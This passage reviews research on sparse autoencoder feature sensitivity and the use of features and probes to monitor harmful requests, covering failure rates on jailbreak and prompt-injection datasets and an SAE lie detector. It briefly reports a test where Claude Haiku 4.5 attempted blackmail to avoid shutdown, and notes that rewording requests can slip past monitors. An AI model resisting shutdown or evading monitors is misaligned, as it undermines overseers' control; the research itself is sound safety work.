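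To test this account, the researchers sorted about 38,000 cases of a selected feature into eight equal groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% of features dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. Overall, about half dropped out.

Some of the features nearest the cutoff may never have fired. When k is 128, the lowest-scoring selected features often have negative scores, which ReLU turns into zero. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence describes the group BIGBANG as transcending language, and the paraphrase says that it surpasses language barriers. One feature fell from rank 128 to rank 155 after the paraphrase, but the example doesn't show whether it had been active on the original sentence.

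The link between margin and dropping out also doesn't prove that competition is the cause, since weak activations would be fragile under any selection rule. The researchers found the same pattern in a JumpReLU SAE, where each feature has its own learned threshold instead of competing for a place. There, 61.8% of the features nearest their thresholds dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. The experiment that varied k is better evidence for competition, though its result has another possible explanation, discussed below.

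Competition matters even more when a text gains content. *Beyond a Bag of Features* adds up to five adjectives to a noun, such as changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" should keep firing. But in a TopK SAE with all its places filled, a feature for "yellow" can become active only if another feature drops out. In the paper's tests of SAEs without this limit, the active features still changed much more than people's sense of the concept would suggest.

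### Training features to keep their rank

If small changes in rank cause the misses, training can target them directly. The researchers' remedy, pairwise rank stabilization, adds a penalty to the SAE's training loss for each feature i that is active on an original text:

max(0, 0.01 − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

Here aᵢ(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase, and B(x′) is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The penalty is zero once the feature scores at least 0.01 above that average.

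On texts not used to choose the method or its settings, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 and increased reconstruction error by only 1%. Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff for every text lowered sensitivity and roughly quadrupled the reconstruction error.

Comparison with unrelated texts makes the gain less impressive. Before the remedy, rare features that were active on a text fired on 69% of its paraphrases, but also on 45% of paraphrases of unrelated texts. Afterwards they fired on 76% and 51%. The difference grew by only one point, so the features had come to fire more readily in general. The earlier correction for chance firing gives a larger improvement, from 43% to 50%.

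The remedy also did little for other models. Sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and fell slightly, from 0.647 to 0.639, on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers point out that fewer than 19% of texts in Gemma had a narrow gap at the cutoff, compared with 54% in GPT-2, so the remedy had less to fix. But Gemma's rare features were much less sensitive than Qwen's, even though 74% of texts in Qwen had a narrow gap. Score scales differ between models, so these shares aren't strictly comparable, but something other than crowding at the cutoff probably causes many of Gemma's misses.

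### Opposite results on width and active features

With generated texts, Tian and colleagues found nearly the reverse: sensitivity fell with width and rose slightly with the number of active features. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main SAEs | TopK, 3,072 to 12,288 features | JumpReLU, 65,000 to 1 million features |
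| Features tested | Fire on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors (the rare group) | Fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens |
| Starting texts | Texts on which the feature fires | Mostly the feature's strongest examples |
| Test texts | Paraphrases | New texts of the same kind |
| Input to the SAE | One average vector per text | One vector per token |

**SAE type and width.** The type of SAE can't fully explain the conflict, because Tian and colleagues saw the same trends, with more noise, in a collection of smaller SAEs that included TopK ones. The range of widths may matter more. In the GPT-2 experiment, the widest SAE had only four times as many features as the narrowest, and noise could hide a small decline. The paraphrase study's check on Gemma-2-9B gives some support to Tian and colleagues. With k fixed at 64, average sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647 as the width rose from 16,384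 to 65,536, though the difference is small and each average covers three SAEs.

"Rare" also means very different things in the two studies. The paraphrase study's rare group starts at features that fire on 0.5% of tokens, which is almost 50 times as often as the average feature in a million-feature SAE with 107 features active per token. In the widest GPT-2 SAEs, about 74% of the features that ever fired were below the 0.5% limit, so the frequency groups excluded them. If extra width mainly adds features that rarely fire, the paraphrase study would miss most of any resulting decline.

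The choice of starting texts could explain why the studies disagree about the number of active features, k. As k rises, a feature can become active on texts where its score is weaker. The paraphrase study includes those texts in its average, and their paraphrases are the ones most likely not to activate the feature.

Suppose that at k = 32 a feature fires on 100 texts and on 80% of their paraphrases. At k = 128 it also fires on 100 weaker texts. If it now fires on 90% of the first group's paraphrases and 30% of the second group's, its measured sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%, even though it detects more paraphrases of the original 100 texts.

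Tian and colleagues start mostly from a feature's strongest examples, so weak activations have much less influence on their result. Sensitivity also rose in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, where the known features determine which instances count. Both results fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test could match features across SAEs with different values of k and test them on the same texts and paraphrases.

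The paraphrase study gives the SAE the average of a text's activation vectors. Before the top-k step and ReLU, a feature's score on this average is the average of its scores on the tokens. In a 40-token text, a feature with a score of 8 on one token and −0.5 on the other 39 would have an average of −0.29, so it wouldn't fire. The method therefore misses many features that respond to a single word, and is more likely to detect those that respond weakly throughout a text.

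This may explain why the supposedly rare features fired so often on unrelated paraphrases. It also means the study's figures measure how features behave on averaged vectors, although the SAEs learned to reconstruct the vectors of individual tokens. Repeating the experiment token by token would show whether the effect of k remains.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

A paraphrase changes many things at once, including words, grammar and emphasis. Serbian allows a more controlled test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and fixed rules convert one to the other. Karne (2026) used the two scripts in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* to test features of Gemma-3-27B, a newer Google model.

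The test used 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude wrote paraphrases and translated them, and native speakers corrected any that had the wrong meaning or sounded unnatural. They corrected 4% of the English paraphrases, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

Karne first compared the whole set of features active on the last token of each sentence. The overlap below is the intersection over union, averaged over all layers. The last column gives the rough percentage of features in one set that are also in the other, calculated as 2J/(1 + J), where J is the overlap and the two sets are assumed to be the same size.

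| What differs | Sentences compared | Overlap | Features that still fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English original and paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| Meaning as well | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

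Changing the script had the smallest effect. By contrast, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that switching from a language's native script to Latin letters almost completely changes which of the units associated with that language are active. Karne suggests that the results differ partly because models rarely see romanized text, whereas both Serbian scripts are in everyday use.

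### Misses in Serbian

Karne then tested individual features against their explanations, which language models had written for the online directory Neuronpedia. To select features that respond to meaning, Karne chose those that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose explanations described content rather than form. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

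| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic/Latin ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features had a sensitivity of 93% to English paraphrases but only 65% to Serbian in Cyrillic. The selection method exaggerates this gap, because every feature had to fire on the English original and the Russian paraphrase. It doesn't favour either Serbian script, so the difference between the Serbian scripts is more trustworthy. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the sensitivities for the two scripts is 1.23 to 1.48 at layer 53, and there is no clear difference at layer 16.

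The gap between English paraphrases and Serbian Cyrillic grows from about 9 points in layer 16 to 28 in layer 53, even after correction for chance firing. The correction is needed because features in layer 16 fired on about 22% of unrelated sentences and those in layer 53 on about 5%, which makes the earlier layer look more sensitive than it is.

Karne tentatively suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. In one large collection of web pages, 40% to 45% are in English, 6% to 7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian. About 70% of Serbian usage was in Latin script, according to a 2016 estimate. Miss rates are higher for the rarer kinds of text, but three languages are too few to separate the effect of the amount of training data from that of other differences between the languages.

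One such difference is how the tokenizer splits words. Serbian takes about 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts. But that test covered all active features, so the tokenizer might matter more for the content features and their misses.

The counting rule is also strict, because a feature must be active on the last token. A feature with the explanation "Olympic athletes" was active on the last token of the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not of the Cyrillic Serbian version. It might have fired on the skier's name there and stopped before the end. Anthropic's rule accepts an activation anywhere in a snippet, so it would count this as a detection.

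### When a feature should stop firing

Some features should stop firing when the form of a text changes. A feature for the word "resource" should stop if a paraphrase replaces that word with "asset", and a feature for Cyrillic letters should stop if the text is converted to Latin script. Of the 5,238 explanations that Karne classified, about 27% described surface form, such as spelling, script or particular tokens. Karne excluded these from the main test because it would have counted their drops in firing as misses, even though the drops were correct.

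A feature can depend on something other than the content its explanation describes. Karne inspected 60 of the Serbian misses by hand. The explanation at least partly matched the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the concept it named was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature with the explanation "emergency preparedness" fired on three versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners but not on the Cyrillic one. If the explanation were right, the feature should not have fired on any of the four. The percentages are rough because one person made these judgements, knowing which script each feature had missed.

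These cases still show that the feature responds differently to two versions of one sentence. Showing that it failed to respond to an instance of the concept described in its explanation also requires checking that the concept is present.

A researcher can test whether a feature tracks wording by changing the wording and the meaning separately. Suppose a feature fires on "The doctor arrived" but not on "The physician arrived". If it also fires on "They tried to doctor the accounts", it probably responds to the word "doctor". If it fires on some sentences about physicians but not on similar ones, it is more likely an unreliable feature for the profession. A third possibility is absorption, where a more specific feature for "physician" fires instead.

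A feature's score before the selection step also helps explain why the feature is lost on a paraphrase. If the score stays clearly positive but the feature falls out of the top k, the SAE has detected the property and the selection rule has discarded it. If the score drops to zero or below, the feature no longer detects what it responded to in the original. *Beyond a Bag of Features* also distinguishes lost features with scores near zero from those with strongly negative scores. A score near zero suggests that the input barely matches the feature, while the paper interprets a strongly negative score as suppression.

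## Harmful-request detection and the use of sensitivity figures

A company might use a "harmful requests" feature to monitor its language model. If the feature doesn't activate on a request, that is good evidence that the request is harmless when the feature is very sensitive, but weak evidence otherwise.

### Inference from a silent feature

Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, s the feature's sensitivity, and f the share of harmless requests on which it fires. By Bayes' rule,

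P(harmful | silent) = (1 − s)h / ((1 − s)h + (1 − f)(1 − h))

With an invented value of 1% for f, sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.3 give these results:

| Chance of harm beforehand | After silence, s = 0.9 | After silence, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.71% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 9.2% | 41% |

A 0.71% chance of harm is low mainly because the chance was only 1% before anyone checked the feature. If 10,000 of a million requests are harmful, the less sensitive feature misses 7,000 of them and the more sensitive one misses 1,000.

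Suppose a feature activates on a fraction s of harmful requests and a fraction f of harmless ones. An activation multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by s/f, which is 90 for the more sensitive feature and 30 for the other. A lack of activation multiplies those odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is 0.10 for the more sensitive feature and 0.71 for the other. A feature with low sensitivity can therefore give useful alerts, even though its failure to activate is only weak evidence that a request is harmless.

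All of this assumes that incoming requests resemble the ones used to measure s. People who want to get past a monitor can reword a request until one version gets through. Even if each wording had an independent 90% chance of activating the feature, the chance of at least one miss in five attempts would be 41%.

### Single features compared with linear probes

The main alternative to using a feature to detect harmful requests is a linear probe trained on labelled examples. Most comparisons report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on a threshold.

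For a single feature, the AUC also sets a minimum for sensitivity. On a harmful request where the feature is silent, its value is zero, so it can at best tie with a harmless request, and a tie counts as half. This means that

AUC ≤ s + (1 − s)/2, and so s ≥ 2 × AUC − 1

An AUC of 0.99 guarantees a sensitivity of at least 98%, while an AUC of 0.64 guarantees only 28%.

In an early comparison, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons, using either all the SAE features or raw activations. The feature classifier did about as well or slightly better on synthetic prompts when it received each feature's highest value in the prompt. Its biggest advantage was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where its AUC was 0.96,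 against 0.90 for raw activations. On prompts written by people, raw activations were slightly better.

The researchers also found a feature that fires on instructions about academic formatting and that the classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. They added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts that the classifiers had caught. Both classifiers then rated almost all of the 900 new prompts harmless, so sensitivity measured on the original prompts would not have predicted this failure.

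In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a clearer negative result. They trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B on harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A second test set came from other sources and used different jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). It also included harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as repeating it in capital letters.

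The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the shifted set. No single feature could separate even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also did well on new examples of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the shifted set. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

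The researchers also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe scored within 0.002 of the one trained on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on shifted data. So the SAE had lost some of the information a detector needs for unfamiliar requests. They add that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not capture it in a short list of features.

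*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes, which used up to 128 features, with other methods on 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar. The SAE probes beat the best alternative on only 2.2% of the tasks, and didn't help on average when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, ordinary probes generally did better.

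One of those tasks was to recognise sentences containing "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. When they tested the phrase alone in 15 other languages, the feature fired less in all of them than in English, and did not fire at all in French. Measured only on English text, its sensitivity would have been at least 98%.

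Kantamneni and colleagues also question the baseline in Anthropic's experiment. Taking the highest value across a prompt makes sense for a feature, but much less for one position in the activation vector, which usually has no meaning of its own. On 60 tasks, SAE probes that used this pooling beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. Their win rate fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to attend to.

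Features may be more useful when there are no labelled examples of harm. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), a detector trained only on safe text averaged an AUC of 0.692 on raw activations and 0.806 on SAE features. That is a large gain, but both figures are far below those of the supervised probes.

### Sensitivity on unfamiliar datasets

DeepMind's figure of 0.999 probably overstates performance in real use. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, trained each detector on all but one, and tested it on the one left out. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in a conventional test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, but 0.912 on left-out datasets. A classifier based on SAE features reached 0.838 on left-out datasets.

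For datasets that contain only attacks, accuracy is the same as sensitivity:

| Dataset left out of training | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 91% | 93% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 43% | 36% |
| InjecAgent (instructions hidden in tool output) | 99% | 100% |
| LLMail (prompt injection) | 71% | 58% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 79% | 65% |

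The SAE sensitivity figures for AdvBench and HarmBench are close to the 0.9 and 0.3 in the Bayes example, even though both collections consist of harmful requests. If a company measured sensitivity on AdvBench but its users wrote requests like those in HarmBench, it would be far too confident that a request was harmless when the detector did not fire. Part of the difference may come from the fixed cut-off of 0.5, since a detector can rank requests well but have its threshold in the wrong place.

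The ranking of the two methods isn't settled either. On Gemma-3-27B, SAE features had the higher average accuracy, 76% against 68%. Fomin also found that, of the 50 most important features in each classifier, 28% in the Llama one and 44% in the Gemma one owed much of their influence to particular training datasets. Removing those features from the Llama classifier barely changed its AUC, so they alone don't explain the drop.

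A model that reads the text may detect plain harmful requests better than a probe on raw activations. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard, a classifier trained for this purpose, caught 97% of them, while the probe caught 65% at a similar rate of false alarms. The probe did better on jailbreaks, catching 60% while Llama Guard caught 29%.

False alarms also increase on difficult prompts. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested Latent Guard, which uses a model's activations to detect harmful prompts, on disguised harmful prompts and similarly disguised harmless ones. At the published threshold, the share of harmful prompts it missed plus the share of harmless prompts it flagged was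 about 1 in every model, as it would be if it flagged prompts at random.

An operator can get some warning of such failures by changing the context or format of a request. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, added irrelevant context to prompts or put them in a new format, and recorded which features repeatedly changed in the same direction. In all 27 SAEs they tested, the added context and new formats affected features more than small edits to words or punctuation did.

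For prompts that a safety classifier got right, they then used five variants of each prompt to predict whether the classifier would fail on at least two of ten further variants. The classifier's confidence on the original prompt alone predicted this with an AUC of 0.863 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.901 for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the effects of the recurring feature changes raised the AUCs to 0.935 and 0.958. When a detector doesn't flag a prompt, that result is therefore less trustworthy if a few harmless format changes move the detector's score a lot.

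### How training data determines which features exist

Researchers can measure sensitivity only for features that the SAE has learned. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. They trained one on the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains conversations with chatbots.

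The researchers compared the Pile SAE and the chat SAE by trying to rebuild the refusal direction from each one's features. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions. The researchers needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

The best chat feature fires mainly on the markers at the end of a harmful request. The closest feature in the Pile SAE often fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so Kissane and colleagues describe it as "referring to harm". If used to detect harmful requests, it would probably fire on news reports about terrorism and miss requests that avoid such words.

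They suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE of this size to have a feature for them. The usual measure of quality, variance explained, gave little sign that the feature was missing. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the Pile SAE explained 75%.

This result comes from one small model with one SAE per dataset, but the other studies also suggest that an SAE's training data affects detection. Adding extra biology text to the SAE's training data improved Anthropic's bioweapons classifier on every dataset except the one written by people. Further training on chats closed about half the gap between DeepMind's SAE detectors and its linear probe. Low sensitivity may reflect what the SAE was trained on, and it doesn't show that the language model fails to recognise harmful requests.

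### Joining features

An operator can raise an alert whenever any of several complementary features fires, like those that Turner and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but the false alarms add up too. Here is an invented example with 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful:

| Features in use | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 300 | 30 | 30% | 91% |
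| + fraud | 550 | 90 | 55% | 86% |
| + hacking | 700 | 240 | 70% | 74% |
| + drugs | 800 | 540 | 80% | 60% |
| + violence | 850 | 1,440 | 85% | 37% |

As features are added, a request that activates none of them is less likely to be harmful. Harmful requests make up 0.70% of the requests that don't activate the weapons feature, and 0.15% of those that don't activate any of the five features. But the violence feature adds 900 false alarms for only 50 more detections, perhaps because it activates on questions about novels and history.

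Adding a feature lowers the group's specificity whenever the share of harmful requests among the new alerts is below the group's current specificity. For the drugs feature, that share is 100 out of 400, or 25%, well below the group's 74% before we added it. If a feature's new alerts were harmful more often than the existing ones, adding it would raise both sensitivity and specificity. The feature's own specificity isn't enough to predict the result, because only its new alerts change the group's figures.

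A classifier that weights the features can do better than a rule that treats every activation alike, but it still has to trade missed cases against false alarms. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a lie detector built from 1,598 SAE features whose explanations contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". It caught most lies with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them raised that rate above 10%. If 1% of 100,000 responses were lies, the first setting would produce about 99 false alarms. The second would produce at least 9,900, and fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be correct.

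A group of features can also detect the familiar forms of a concept and miss the rest. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* warns that a combination of features can detect an unfamiliar concept accurately but cover only part of its meaning.

### Conclusions that a low figure still allows

When joining features causes too many false alarms, a researcher can narrow the explanation instead. If 320 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the example are about weapons, and these include all 300 that the weapons feature detects, its sensitivity to them is 94%. When the feature does not activate, that is then good evidence that a request is not a harmful one about weapons, but it should not be taken as evidence that the request is not a harmful one about fraud.

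Sometimes the explanation needs replacing altogether. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, which implies a sensitivity of at least 97.8%. Its automatically written explanation described it as detecting the names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone testing the feature against that explanation might have dismissed a very good detector of Italian places.

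If neither option works, the researcher has to give up any claim based on a feature not firing. Suppose an auditor writes that a model wasn't planning to deceive a user because its "deception" feature never fired. If the prior probability of deception was 10% and the feature's sensitivity is 0.3, the probability of deception is still about 7% when the feature doesn't fire. The auditor can still report that the feature fired in certain conversations and what those had in common, because that claim depends on specificity.

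If a harmful-requests feature fires less often over time, there may be fewer harmful requests, or users may have found wordings that the feature misses. For example, a drop in its firing rate from 0.9% of requests to 0.3% could come entirely from a fall in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.3, with the share of harmful requests unchanged. To tell these explanations apart, the operator has to measure sensitivity again on recent requests.

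Low sensitivity matters less when the goal is to estimate how many requests are harmful. If a feature with a sensitivity of 0.3 fires on 0.3% of requests and almost never on harmless ones, about 1% of requests are harmful. This estimate can be accurate even though the feature misses most of them, as long as its sensitivity is known and stable.

### What the feature does to the output

Even a perfect detector may have no influence on the model's answer. Smith and colleagues labelled a request as harmful whether or not the model refused it, so their scores measure how well a detector recognises harm and don't measure refusals. To learn whether a feature affects refusals, a researcher has to change the feature and see what the model does. Kissane and colleagues did this by removing the direction of their best chat feature from the model's activations and giving the model 100 harmful instructions.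 This prevented refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 gives an example of two features that look alike from the input side. Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two features for "green" fired on the same token in the question, had similar activating examples and directly promoted similar output words. Suppressing one of them changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

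The two features differ in which later features they connect to. The feature that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects mostly to features for hex colour codes, the strings that represent colours in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

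They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
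|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using activating examples alone was barely better than guessing. Adding information about later features helped, but even the best score was closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. The sample was also small, with only ten groups.

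The same problem came up in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Several features related to desperation had similar activating examples, but increasing only one of them made the model attempt blackmail. A sensitivity test could easily give all these features the same score, because they respond to similar texts.

Sensitivity limits how much of a model's behaviour a feature can explain. If a feature is at zero throughout a request, suppressing it changes nothing, so it can't have caused a refusal of that request. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a test set and its "harmful requests" feature fires on 30% of them. Even if the feature causes the refusal every time it fires, something else must cause the other 70% of refusals.
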